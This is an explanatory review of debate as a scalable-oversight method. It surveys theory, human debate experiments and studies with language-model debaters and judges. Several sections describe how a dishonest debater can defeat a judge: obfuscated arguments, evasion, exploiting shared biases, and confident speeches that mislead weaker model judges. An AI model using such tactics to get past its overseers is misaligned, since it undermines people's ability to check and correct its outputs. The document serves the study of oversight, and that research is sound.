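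Li and colleagues measure this with fractional block sensitivity (ρ). Roughly, ρ is higher when a liar can spread the errors needed to flip the conclusion more thinly over the sub-claims. It is 4 when two-thirds of the evidence supports a majority claim, and n when all of n sub-claims must be true. At each level of the argument, Bob has at least a 1/ρ chance of choosing a false sub-claim, so over d levels he has at least a 1/ρ^d chance of reaching a false statement that the judge can check. Repeating the debate somewhat more than ρ^d times makes it very likely that he catches the lie. With five levels, 99 sub-claims per claim and ρ = 4, there are about 9.5 billion statements to check, but ρ^d is only 1,024.

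Summing 1,024 numbers scores badly on this measure. Each total depends on two others that must both be right, so ρ is 2, and over ten levels ρ^d is 1,024. If Bob picks halves at random, he gains nothing over adding up the list himself.

The protocol has two advantages over prover-estimator debate, an earlier design for the same class of problems. Its guarantee holds for each question, not just on average, and honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol that treats human judgement as a black box can do substantially better on these problems.

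The formal results still assume that the human answer at the bottom is correct, and that the honest side can find a decomposition with low sensitivity. Some true claims have no such decomposition. A mathematical proof that needs all fifty of its steps has a sensitivity of 50, so Bob may be able to win by objecting to it even if it is valid. Requiring low sensitivity seems more reasonable on policy questions, because a recommendation that one doubtful study could reverse probably should not win.

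A similar condition can make the second debater unnecessary. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) presents protocols in which a single AI system convinces the judge. According to Li and colleagues, these protocols work when the computation tolerates a small share of corrupted oracle answers, or when the oracle has a particular algebraic structure.

### Debaters who have to learn the judge

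Lechner and colleagues (November 2026) doubt that extra computing power is the right way to think about what AI knows and people do not. They argue that a very capable system is more likely to be ahead because it has learned facts about the world. In their model, the debaters start out knowing only a set of rules the judge might be using, and they have to work out the right answers from one verdict after another.

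Scoring debaters by wins and losses can fail in this setting. Lechner and colleagues give an example in which one of two possible arguments is decisive and the other leaves the verdict up to the critic. A critic who prepares for the worst case expects to lose every round to an unbeatable proposer, so it rates all strategies as equally good, including one that always helps the proposer win. If the critic uses that strategy, a proposer that starts with the wrong answer and the indecisive argument, as happens a quarter of the time, never learns better. If the critic's score counts only the losses it could have avoided, the expected number of wrong answers falls to at most 1.5, however long training lasts.

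A real training algorithm rewards a critic for each win against the opponent it actually faces, so it is unlikely to produce a critic this passive. It is harder to dismiss the result that, in some cases, even with the improved score, opposed debaters can give wrong answers in half of all rounds, while debaters who cooperate to learn the judge's rule make at most one mistake. The 2018 proposal relies on opposition to expose lies, and Lechner and colleagues suggest exploring cooperation as well.

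The results on a fallible judge are also discouraging. Suppose cooperating debaters can learn a task from a perfect judge with at most d mistakes. If the judge gets k rounds wrong, then on some tasks the debaters must make a number of mistakes proportional to d times k. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the true label after each guess, the error rate eventually settles near the rate of wrong labels, but in debate it may never do so.

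The simplified model assumes that verdicts are yes or no, that the environment picks the hardest possible sequence of questions, and that the debaters know in advance which rules the judge might be using. The bounds therefore describe learning in the worst case, and measuring typical performance would take experiments.

### Judges who are wrong in the same direction

Changing the debate protocol may not fix systematic errors in human judgment. Irving describes debate as a quick way to evaluate a very large computation. A complete evaluation would follow every branch of the argument. If people are biased in the same direction throughout, even the complete evaluation may give an unsafe answer, and debate would only reach the same answer faster.

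UK AISI's *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a May 2025 post by Irving, proposes a partial remedy. It assumes that the judge is wrong on at most a small fraction ε of questions, though nobody knows which ones. Bob may choose up to that fraction of possible questions and change the judge's answers to them however he likes. If both debaters have unlimited power, Alice can win only with an argument that would survive any such set of errors. An argument resting on a single look-up would usually fail, because Bob could change the answer to that question.

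The post leaves open which questions ε should be measured on. People might be wrong on 1% of the questions they normally meet but on most of the unfamiliar questions that trained debaters steer them towards. A commenter asked how anyone could measure ε on questions with no known answers. The respondent suggested that larger teams of experts with more time could sometimes supply better answers for comparison. Failing that, researchers could raise ε until debate stopped being useful and then lower it a little. The respondent admitted that the second option "isn't amazing", because the safety margin would depend on how large an ε the developer could tolerate. It was also unclear whether the idea would work for debaters with limited computing power.

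Voudouris, who warned that debaters can exploit a judge's systematic biases, suggested a jury of people as a partial remedy in the February 2026 talk *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*. Juries help when the jurors' errors are mostly unrelated, but they can make things worse when the jurors share a bias. If seven jurors vote independently and each is right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 71% of the time. A skilled liar would look for questions on which the jurors share a bias. If that bias leaves each of them right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 29% of the time.

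Carro and colleagues tested juries of three to seven judges in 2026, partly in response to a paper in which Voudouris and co-authors made the same case. When people's votes were weighted, group accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Panels of language models showed no significant gain under any of the rules, even with more judges. In panels of copies of one model, correct minorities switched to a wrong answer more often than incorrect minorities switched to the right one, even though the correct minorities had reported more confidence. The pattern reversed in panels of different models.

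## What did debates between people reveal that the theory had not?

In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell (2019) proposed putting people in every role because language models were then too weak to debate. Two people would debate and a third would judge, and researchers would apply what they learned once machines could debate.

Irving and Askell suspected that debate amplifies the judge's existing tendencies. Judges willing to accept corrections would become less biased, while those who welcome any argument for an existing prejudice would become more biased. Debate would then work only above some threshold of judging ability, and nobody knew whether people were above it.

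A useful test question is hard to find. The experimenters must know an answer that the judge doesn't. A false answer has to sound plausible, the full argument has to be too long to write out, and the judge must be able to check at least a few facts. The debaters' manner must not give the liar away. In one trial game, two debaters saw a photograph of a cat or a dog and argued over which it was, while the judge saw only the rectangles they drew and one pixel revealed by each. The honest debater usually won. But a judge could have ruined the game by giving each player fifteen seconds to name as many details as possible, since people find it hard to invent a picture that quickly, though an AI might not.

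Irving and Askell also describe informal debates on theoretical computer science. In an early one, a layperson who was present throughout misunderstood the question and sided with the liar. Judges said little in that format, so the honest debater never learned of the misunderstanding. In a later debate, the judge could ask questions at any point, and everyone who judged it picked the honest side. Two debates are limited evidence, but they revealed a problem that the 2018 theorem leaves out, because its judge never misreads the question.

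### Physics puzzles at OpenAI

A more sustained attempt began at OpenAI later in 2019. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes debates on questions from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need little mathematics but a firm grasp of the concepts. In one, an ice cube with a large air bubble floats in water, and the reader has to work out whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when the ice melts. One debater honestly defended the right answer against another who defended a wrong one. The team wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time after reading for at most ten minutes.

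The team first planned to show transcripts to online crowdworkers and compare their accuracy with baselines, but the workers rushed. The team then brought in clever, motivated judges who could question the debaters and who spent about an hour on each debate, but the results were still unreliable. So the researchers gave up on statistical comparisons and instead repeatedly ran debates, identified what had let the liar win, and changed the rules to prevent it.

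In early debates, dishonest debaters evaded questions by pretending not to understand them, asking new ones, or repeating the most appealing part of their case. This made it hard for the honest debater to steer the debate to the weak point of a false argument, which should be possible in theory. In response, the team had each debater break an answer into a few short claims. The other debater objected to some of them, and the next round dealt with a single disputed claim.

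The new rules exposed a problem with ambiguity. One dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes from an iceberg, the iceberg sinks lower and displaces more water, so the tub overflows. If "the iceberg" means the ice alone, it does displace more water, but the tub need not overflow. If it means the ice and the air together, greater displacement would make the tub overflow, but the displacement does not increase. The dishonest debater could use whichever meaning suited the step under attack, and the honest debater had 250 characters to explain this to someone who knew little physics.

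The team's answer was cross-examination, which means questioning separate copies of a debater. The later proofs also use this method. A copy from earlier in the debate does not know which claim is now in dispute, so a liar must either keep to one meaning or risk giving two different ones. Nobody can copy a person, so the human version let debaters go back and replay the debate when an answer surprised them. In the formal model, cross-examination also enlarges the class of problems that debate can settle.

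Barnes and Christiano list several more fixes in *Debate update*. A liar could keep a debate going forever by returning to the same question, so debaters had to give up a little of their score to choose the next topic. Rewarding wins also encouraged overconfidence. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true and the honest debater says so, while the liar says 99.99%. The liar's figure looks better 98 times out of 100. The team therefore scored the debaters' stated probabilities directly. Under a logarithmic rule, the liar loses about five times as much in the two cases where the claim is false as it gains in the other 98 combined.

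### An argument whose flaw nobody can find

The repairs stopped working when the team reached obfuscated arguments. In the earlier dispute over 1,024 numbers, Bob could find the false half by adding it up himself, but he has no such way to find the false part of an obfuscated argument.

Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with a 617-digit number. A quick mathematical test shows that the number is not prime, and the honest debater offers a proof that the test is reliable. The liar insists that the number is prime and divides this into two claims: it has no prime factor below some value X, and none above X. The liar chooses X so that the two claims look equally likely. The honest debater knows that at least one of them is false, but anyone who could reliably tell which could also factor the number, and that is far beyond either debater. The honest debater can only say that there is a mistake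 somewhere, and the liar can say the same about the proof that the test is reliable.

Barnes and Christiano do not think this case would make debate fail, because a judge could learn that finding factors is very hard and so would not expect the honest debater to find the error. They found cases in the physics puzzles that were harder to recognise, and worked out a general recipe for such cases.

Suppose both debaters in the water example know that phosphate will not work. The critic knows this from long experience of similar cities but could not fully explain the chemistry. The proposer picks a related claim that neither can settle, such as that a certain mineral lines the city's pipes. The proposer then argues that the mineral is there, and that if it is, phosphate will work. At least one of these statements must be false, but the critic cannot tell which. The proposer defends each statement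 in the same way, using a new claim that has about an even chance of being true, and repeats the process.

In Barnes and Christiano's formal-logic version, each round doubles the number of statements, and exactly one statement at the bottom is false. Ten rounds produce 1,024 statements, so each is 99.9% likely to be true. A judge who checks fifty at random has about a 5% chance of finding the false one.

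Changing the burden of proof doesn't help, because the liar wins if an argument stands until someone locates a flaw, and can defeat any long honest argument if a general suspicion is enough to reject it. The honest arguments were long too. The team mapped out some of them, and each had around thirty parts with less than half of the argument filled in. For the honest side to win on a single part, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably too much to ask. As far as they could tell, a liar could construct a convincing obfuscated argument for every physics question they were studying.

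### Did experiment or theory find it?

Irving told 80,000 Hours in 2026 that the problem "was found first in empirics", and that a theoretical model of it is easy to write down. Barnes and Christiano give experiments less of the credit in their own account. They say that Irving and others had raised the general worry years before that the best move might take more computation than the debaters had. Barnes and Christiano added that people could often create this situation in plain language, and that the result looked much like an honest argument. After the physics debates, creating it looked like a tactic that a liar could use on many questions, whereas a theorist might have set the worry aside as a rare case. The evidence was a set of worked examples, however, and not a measured success rate.

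Researchers still needed theory to explain why the repairs had stopped working. The earlier repairs dealt with liars who were evasive, vague or inconsistent, but an obfuscated argument can be precise and consistent. The 2018 theorem assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, who would find the false statement in such an argument. Barnes and Christiano concluded that if the honest debater's computing power is limited, one can essentially trust only the conclusions that debater is able to verify. In complexity terms, this shrinks the range of claims debate can settle from PSPACE to MA, the class of claims with proofs short enough to write out and check quickly, with some use of randomness. But for those claims, the two sides could write out their whole arguments and a model could check every step, without a debate.

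More adjustments of the same kind would therefore probably have failed. The honest debater needed a task other than pointing to the flaw, and theorists later supplied one in prover-estimator debate. Barnes and Christiano thought machine-learning experiments or theory would be better than further debates between people for studying the remaining question, which was how far to trust what a model has learned from data but cannot justify step by step.

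This history supports the moderate case for experiments. A few people arguing about icebergs quickly found problems with evasion and ambiguity, along with fixes that seemed to help. But without the formal model, they might have spent another year changing the rules.

### A null result and a positive one

The physics team had stopped measuring accuracy, so it could not say how much debate helps a judge. Researchers at NYU studied this using multiple-choice questions about science-fiction stories. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues first gave judges one argument for each of two answers (*Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, 2022), then added a round of rebuttals (*Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, 2022). Neither study found a benefit, but Michael and colleagues found one a year later.

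| Study | Judges | Access to the story | Length of debate | Accuracy with debate | Accuracy in the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, one turn | 194 crowdworkers | Whole story, for 90 seconds | One argument per side | 71.7% (about half the questions) | 73.3% (quotes, no arguments) |
| Parrish and colleagues, two turns | 16 screened freelancers | Whole story, for 5 minutes per judgement | One argument and one rebuttal per side | 72.2% | 74.8% (quotes, no arguments) |
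| Michael and colleagues | 19 people who also debated | Only what the debaters quoted | Until the judge stopped it | 84% | 74% (consultancy) |

In the one-turn study, fourteen freelance writers each argued for an assigned answer in at most 500 characters, with up to three quotations, and earned a bonus whenever a judge chose it. On the questions shown in the table, judges who saw only the story were right 68.0% of the time. Adding the quotations raised their accuracy by about five percentage points, and adding the arguments did not raise it further. Ten extra words also made judges 1.2 percentage points more likely to choose an answer.

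Poor writing does not seem to explain why the arguments didn't help judges in the two-turn study. The researchers rated a sample of the arguments and rebuttals at more than seven out of ten on average, and at least 85% of the rebuttals clearly responded to the other side. When the researchers changed the payments so that judges were better off abstaining unless they were at least 75% sure, the arguments still made no significant difference.

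Michael and colleagues recruited twelve members of NYU's debating team, six members of the research group and a master's student. They compared 154 debates with 96 consultancies. If debate and consultancy were equally good, a difference as large as the one they found would arise by chance about 4% of the time. Debates were also shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds compared with 4.0 for consultancies, and judges decided them after seeing only 3.5% of the story. Consultants who argued for the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time. In about half of the consultancies that judges got wrong, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. In a debate, an opponent would have had every reason to quote that evidence.

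### What changed between them

Michael and colleagues suggest three reasons for the different results, one of which is that their judges could not read the story. Parrish and colleagues' judges could skim it and ignore the arguments. In a survey after the one-turn study, nearly a quarter of respondents said they mistrusted the arguments and chose to ignore them.

Debates between people also showed that length matters. If a debate ends after one rebuttal, nobody can answer a lie in that rebuttal. Judges in the 2023 study could always ask for another round, and they did worse when they stopped early. In a third of the debates they got wrong, they had stopped after a single round or immediately after changing their minds.

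The judges could also ask questions. Irving and Askell had noticed that this mattered in their computer science debates, and Michael and colleagues noticed it again in their pilots. When judges couldn't ask questions, honest debaters overestimated how clear their case was and ended the debate too soon. This is the only one of the three explanations that two separate projects had observed, although both did so informally.

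All three things changed at once, so the studies cannot show how much each contributed. The comparison also changed, which may matter just as much. Parrish and colleagues asked whether arguments help a judge who already has quotations chosen by both sides. Michael and colleagues asked whether two opposed experts are better than one expert who lies half the time. Much of debate's value may lie in getting each side to produce its evidence, so the same debates could fail the first test and pass the second. To find out, Michael and colleagues would have needed a group of judges who saw both sides' quotations without the arguments.

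The positive result is also fairly fragile. The researchers began collecting debates in February 2023 but did not develop consultancy until June, by which time some of the participants had changed. When they allowed for differences between judges, the advantage of debate only just remained significant (p = 0.049).

### People as stand-ins for models

Irving and Askell worried most that experiments would lead researchers to accept a method that does not work. People may lie badly because they dislike it or lack practice, so the honest side could win for reasons that would not apply to a trained model. Michael and colleagues accept that their debaters may have missed strong dishonest strategies. This makes their positive result less secure than the negative one from the physics debates, where people found a winning lie even though they had to construct it by hand.

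Michael and colleagues did not find obfuscated arguments to be a significant problem. But their task gave a dishonest debater little opportunity to use them, because an honest debater could often refute a false claim by quoting the story. The physics debaters had no such text to settle their disputes. An experimenter who had used only hidden stories could easily have missed the problem.

The human debaters made honest mistakes too. In 46% of the debates that judges got wrong, the debater with the right answer had not used important evidence well. More skilful debaters would make fewer such mistakes, but they would also be better at defending the wrong answer.

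Michael and colleagues also tried GPT-4 as the debater and the consultant, still with human judges. Accuracy was 78% in debates and 80% in consultancies, not a significant difference. GPT-4 used much less evidence than the human debaters, and 35% of what it quoted in debates was material it had already quoted. It also lied unconvincingly as a consultant, since judges were right 87% of the time when it argued for the wrong answer and only 74% when it argued for the right one. An opponent can add little when lies are this easy to spot, so the comparison could not show whether debate would help against a model that lied well.

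## When does debate help a judge if the models are not trained for it?

By 2024, language models could argue well enough to replace human debaters, and researchers often used a model as the judge too. Most experiments since then have prompted existing models to debate without training them on the judge's verdicts. Skipping this training makes it easier to repeat an experiment on many tasks. How useful debate has seemed in these experiments has depended on the task, the judge and what debate was compared with.

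### From one reading task to nine

Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used the NYU group's task, in which the judge cannot read the story, with a model arguing each side. Model judges were right 76% of the time after a debate and human judges 88%, compared with 48% and 60% without help. A judge model that had the full text was right 92.5% of the time.

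Unlike more persuasive debaters, more persuasive consultants made judges less accurate, because consultants improved most at defending wrong answers. Khan and colleagues point out that RLHF had already made the models good at arguing for correct answers and poor at arguing for incorrect ones.

The Google DeepMind study *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested whether these results carried over to other tasks. It used nine tasks with 128 questions each. In three of them, only the debaters could read an article containing the answer. In the other six, which included mathematics, logic, college exam questions and questions about images, the judge saw everything the debaters saw. Gemini 1.5 Pro debated, and the judges were Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Pro itself.

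When judges could not see the article, debate helped all of them except Gemma 7B, the weakest. On text questions where nothing was hidden, GPT-3.5 did better after a debate than when it answered alone (p = 0.037), Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no significant difference, and Gemma 7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro did worse. Kenton and colleagues consider GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro the most informative cases, because Gemma was probably too weak to follow the arguments and Gemini 1.5 Pro was no weaker than the debaters. On the image questions, which only Gemini 1.5 Pro could judge, debate made no significant difference.

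Much of the 28-point gain in Khan and colleagues' experiment may therefore have come from finding evidence, and little from arguing about it. Every judge in the DeepMind study did best when it read the article itself. Finding evidence is still useful, since a critic who points the city official to page 61 of an eighty-page report saves the official hours of reading. But debate is also supposed to help when the official could read every page and still not understand the chemistry.

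The paper also gives two reasons to be cautious about the weak results. Developers train models far more to answer questions than to judge debates, so the models may be bad judges. The debaters had also been through RLHF, partly for honesty, which may have made them poor liars. Stronger debaters did make judges slightly more accurate, mostly on tasks where the judge could not see the article.

### A consultant free to choose its answer

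Debate beat consultancy on every task in the DeepMind study, but Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that consultancy is probably a weak baseline. A judge who always believes a consultant with an assigned answer scores only 50%, because half the assigned answers are wrong.

Fabien Roger's *Open consultancy* (2024) proposed letting the model choose which answer to argue for. Roger argued that this could work even with a model that might be scheming, as long as its developers trained it to produce the most convincing answers and justifications it could. Kenton and colleagues tried a version without this training, and the consultant chose the correct answer on 84% of the text questions where nothing was hidden from the judge. A judge who always agreed with the consultant would therefore score 84% on those questions without overseeing anything.

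Debate lost its advantage when the researchers compared the open consultant with open debate, in which one debater defends the answer it would have given anyway and an opponent must defend the other answer. On the tasks with hidden articles, judges were more accurate with the open consultant. On the other tasks, the strongest judge was about equally accurate with either method, and weaker judges were less accurate with debate.

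Overall accuracy does not show a difference that matters for training, however. In open consultancy, judges were about as likely to believe a consultant who had chosen the wrong answer as one who had chosen the right one. In open debate, judges rejected many more of the wrong answers, but also more of the right ones.

Suppose an adviser answers 100 questions and gets 84 right. A judge that approves everything is accurate 84% of the time, and 16 of the 100 answers it rewards are wrong. A more sceptical judge catches 8 of the 16 errors but also rejects 12 good answers. Its accuracy falls to 80%, but 8 of the 80 answers it rewards are wrong, or 10% instead of 16%. The second judge may well be better for a developer worried about rewarding bad work.

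Later studies therefore use a score called macro-F1. For right answers, the F1 score is

2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses),

and the same formula gives a separate score for wrong answers. Macro-F1 is the average of the two. The judge who approves everything gets 0.91 on right answers and 0 on wrong ones, for an average of 0.46. The sceptical judge gets 0.88 and 0.44, for an average of 0.66.

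Researchers disagree about whether open consultancy is the right comparison. Akbir Khan objected that non-expert judges cannot tell truth from lies when they hear only one side. Khan could write plausible arguments both that the square root of three is rational and that it is irrational, and a judge who heard only one might accept it. In a debate, the judge has to compare them. In a discussion of *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, a commenter suggested training the consultant to be convincing and slightly bad, as a harder test of whether the judge's approval still favours honesty.

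That test would separate two things the existing experiments mix together. A prompted open consultant is mostly right because its developer trained it to be helpful and accurate. It is a fair stand-in for today's models, and debate ought to beat it. But we can learn little from it about an adviser whose training rewarded it only for the judge's approval.

### When both debaters are wrong

Assigning opposite answers to the two debaters also guarantees that one of them is right. Elasky and Nakasako (February 2026), of Palaestra Research, removed that guarantee in *Inference-time generative debates on coding and reasoning tasks*. Their debaters wrote their own solutions to programming tasks and visual puzzles, and the judge could rule that both were right or both were wrong.

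Debate did worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 conditions and better in only one. In nearly every condition, a judge who saw the proposed solutions without any speeches did at least as well as one who read the arguments.

The worst results came from programming tasks on which GPT-5-mini played both debaters and the smaller GPT-5-nano judged. Given only the solutions, the judge endorsed 30% of the wrong ones. This rose to 39% when two consultants defended their solutions separately, and to 90% in debates. When both solutions were wrong, the judge's verdict was correct 62% of the time with consultants and 11% with debaters. Elasky and Nakasako think the judge sees two confident speakers answering each other's objections and concludes that one of them must be right.

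An experiment with assigned sides could not have found that both debaters sometimes defend a wrong answer. The 2018 theorem doesn't cover this case either, because debaters who play optimally would not do this. But a laboratory would run into it whenever its model didn't know the answer.

The study also found that faulty tasks can produce misleading results. Of the 1,140 original programming tasks, 171 had broken tests and 208 had ambiguous instructions. Repairing them raised the judge's measured accuracy by 20 to 25 percentage points, more than most of the effects that debate researchers are trying to detect. The debates helped expose these faults, since two models arguing over a solution often disagreed about what the task required.

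*Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments* (2026) likewise recommends letting both debaters propose the same answer. It also recommends training the judge on exactly the quantity the debate is meant to produce.

### When the critic is worth hearing

Three months later, the same group reported a much better result with a different design. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, May 2026), one model proposed a solution, a second copy of the model decided whether to agree with it, and a weaker judge then ruled on the solution. The paper compared this with open consultancy, in which the same proposer defended its solution without a critic.

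The researchers used 976 competitive programming problems and the 120 puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, in which a solver must work out a rule from a few coloured grids and apply it to a new one. The judge saw the whole problem and the proposed solution. The researchers also reviewed transcripts to see how often a judge that reached the right verdict had worked through the problem for itself.

| Debater and judge | Task | Gain in macro-F1 from debate, in points | Judge checked for itself, consultancy | Judge checked for itself, debate |
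|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 14.0 (7.3 with a simpler prompt) | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 1.4 (not significant) | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 (not significant) | 67% | 53% |

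On the three pairings that improved, the share of wrong solutions the judge endorsed fell by 7 to 10 percentage points with debate, and the judge rejected about as many correct solutions as before. For example, a critic might offer an input on which the program failed, and the judge could try it.

Elasky and colleagues identify two conditions for debate to help. The critic must be better at telling right solutions from wrong ones than a judge who sees only the solution, and the judge must treat the critic's objection as a claim to check. In the water example, a judge who does this looks up the acidity figure on page 61. A judge who doesn't writes that the critic considers the trial unsuitable while the proposer disagrees, then picks a side.

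The critic's advantage over the judge in classifying solutions predicts whether debate helps. All five debaters were better at checking solutions than at producing them, including the two whose judges gained nothing from debate. In those two cases, the judge could already classify solutions about as well as the critic. Elasky and colleagues recommend measuring the critic's advantage over the judge on the intended task before using debate to assign rewards.

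The theorems assume a judge that always runs the check, so the second condition does not appear in them. A proof would not have shown that a critic's presence could make a judge check less, as it did for gpt-oss-20B.

Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, and Elasky and colleagues call theirs a hypothesis. The two conditions also failed in the same pairings, so the data cannot show whether either alone would be enough. In every pairing the debater and judge came from the same developer, usually from the same model family, so they may share blind spots. The results also depended on the prompt. The simpler one in the table halved the apparent benefit of debate for the larger Qwen pair, because it raised the consultancy score and left the debate score almost unchanged.

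### A capability threshold?

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal rewrote their online account of the work in June. The new version, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, adds mathematics problems, bringing the total to eight pairings, and reports that debate helped in five. It also says that debate helps once the judge passes a capability threshold that varies by subject. Weaker judges summarised the arguments instead of checking them, and made elementary arithmetic mistakes when they did check.

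The mathematics results fit a threshold only loosely. The gpt-oss pair, which had gained nothing on programming, scored 0.746 with debate and 0.682 with consultancy, but its judge scored 0.750 when it saw the solution with no speeches. The consultant's defence had lowered the judge's score, and the critic seems to have done little more than restore it. Measured against the bare solution instead of consultancy, the larger Qwen pair's gain on mathematics falls from about 15 points to 5, while its gain on programming and the gains of the two puzzle pairings remain large. Only four of the eight pairings show a clear advantage over both full consultancy and the bare solution.

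The rewrite also casts doubt on whether good judges check the critic's claims. For the larger Qwen pair, the judge's recall (roughly, the share of cases it labelled correctly) was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Questions that fool a critic are probably harder, which would explain part of the drop, but Elasky and colleagues think much of the judge's behaviour is "likely just rubber stamping". In the May paper, judges in the successful pairings scored within three points of the critic's own macro-F1, as would a judge who simply copied the critic.

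This matters because the critic was free to agree or disagree, and nothing rewarded it for winning. A commenter who had worked on adversarial debate said the setup sounded like "a scaffolded grader", and that scalable oversight needs tests in which the two sides are opposed. Copying the verdict of a better-informed model works as long as that model is trying to be accurate, and a developer who could count on that would have much less need for debate. Elasky and colleagues replied that they plan to train models in both the cooperative and the adversarial versions.

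The same commenter worried that macro-F1 might favour debate by rewarding judges who split their verdicts more evenly. For the larger Qwen pair on programming, the researchers found that random guessing at the two judges' approval rates produced a gap of about one point, compared with the observed 14. Plain accuracy also rose by 7.6 to 10.9 points on the three successful pairings from May.

### Can models stand in for human judges?

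Most of these experiments used a model as the judge to save money and time, assuming that a weak model facing a strong one resembles a person facing a superhuman system. Carro and colleagues tested both people and models as judges of the same debates, in which Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of 100 questions about ten scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic aircraft. They ran five experiments with 507 people in total and more than 40 experiments with models.

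Carro and colleagues wanted to know whether debate could correct a mistaken belief. Michael and colleagues had acknowledged that their own judges started with no strong opinion, so their study could not show how debate fares against confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already thinks. Carro and colleagues chose participants so that about half began with a false general belief, such as that supersonic aircraft had never existed, which made certain specific falsehoods more tempting.

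After reading a debate, people's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028). With consultancy, it barely changed, from 51.3% to 48.8%. These results are encouraging, although people were still wrong more than 40% of the time after a debate. Confident verdicts were more reliable. In a larger pool that included people who later deliberated in groups, 61.3% of all verdicts were right, compared with 75% of those given with confidence of at least 85 out of 100. Only about a quarter of verdicts were that confident.

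The models showed no consistent pattern. Without any instruction about what to believe, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that was not quite statistically significant. Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, about the level of guessing.

To imitate mistaken people, the researchers told some models to hold the false general belief. Debate raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 3.5% to 20.2%, but GPT-5.2's fell from 16.7% to 5.6%. These figures are hard to interpret because the instructions told the models to answer from their assigned point of view, but also to change their minds if the debate gave them strong enough reasons. A model that kept the false belief may have been following the first instruction.

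Most of the larger models that received no instructions did far better than the human participants, so the study doesn't show that people make better judges. These models had probably seen the facts in training, which left little for them to learn from debate. But the study does undermine the use of models as substitutes for human judges. A model told to believe something false isn't much like a person who actually believes it, and a model may already know an answer that a person doesn't. Results with model judges, good or bad, may therefore not carry over to human judges.

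A laboratory that intends to use a model as the judge in training, however, needs to know how that particular model behaves, because two capable models moved in opposite directions on the same debates.

### Research that made people surer of wrong answers

Human judges have a weakness that hidden-story experiments could not reveal, because the judges in those experiments had no other way to look into the question. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) gave 106 British freelancers 48 questions each on surgery, contract law, evidence law and translation from Lojban, an invented language. The participants saw GPT-4's answer to each question, knowing that its answers were usually but not always right, and then spent about twenty minutes researching the question online. Half also received a list of GPT-4's suggestions for what to research to check its answer.

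GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions. The participants were right on 74% without the suggestions and 73% with them, so they would have done about as well by accepting every answer and doing no research. The research also made them more confident in GPT-4's answers, even when those answers were wrong. Many participants said they had found nothing to contradict the model and took this as confirmation. Participants still moved less towards wrong answers than towards right ones.

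The suggested research probably didn't help because much of it didn't point towards the correct answer. On the questions GPT-4 got wrong, experts judged that only 39% of the suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert there. A critic in a debate has a reason to point to the strongest objection, so this experiment did not test what debate is supposed to add. An earlier experiment by the same team came closer to testing that. People who could chat with GPT-3.5 were right 69% of the time, and those who also read one argument for each answer were right 73% of the time. The model alone was right 75% of the time.

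Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed the 2022 study by Bowman and colleagues, in which people using a chat assistant scored higher than the assistant did alone and higher than they did unaided. On the exam questions, participants were most accurate when they exchanged no messages with the assistant, and each additional message was associated with slightly lower odds of a correct answer. People may have talked longer about harder questions, but the pattern also fits a strategy of answering what one knows and trusting the model on everything else.

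That strategy can produce impressive results without any real oversight. Suppose a person knows the answers to 40 questions out of 100 and defers to the model on the other 60, where it is right 65% of the time. Together they get 79 right. The benefit disappears once the model can answer every question the person can, which is the situation scalable oversight is meant for. The strategy could not have worked on the story questions in the 2022 study, because participants had no time to read the stories, and the reanalysis found no such pattern on those questions.

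Recchia and colleagues conclude that studies of oversight should use open consultancy as a baseline. They knew of no published test with human judges and a frontier model as the consultant in which any oversight method had beaten it. Carro and colleagues' later result does not provide one, because their consultant defended an assigned answer. Recchia also co-authored Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues' *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy* (2026), which studies debate itself rather than these simpler forms of help.

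### Why did rebuttals add so little?

In the 2018 theorem, each additional round of debate lets the judge settle harder questions. The experiments with prompted models show almost no sign of this. When Kenton and colleagues cut their 2024 debates from three rounds to one, accuracy did not change significantly. Elasky and colleagues removed the rebuttals, leaving only the solution and the critic's opening statement. On the successful pairings, the judge gave the same verdict as it had with them 94 to 99% of the time.

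The debates between people had suggested otherwise, since judges who stopped early did worse. The difference may be because models not trained for debate do not know how to use a second round. Kenton and colleagues suggest that training might teach models to answer an opponent's last point. Elasky and colleagues limit their conclusion in the same way. Their experiment concerns the verdict on a finished debate, and speeches that do not change the verdict could still be useful in training.

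The tasks may matter just as much. One input that makes a program fail can settle a dispute about the program, so the critic's first statement may contain everything the judge needs. The dispute over 1,024 numbers took ten rounds of narrowing down, and none of these experiments used questions chosen to need that.

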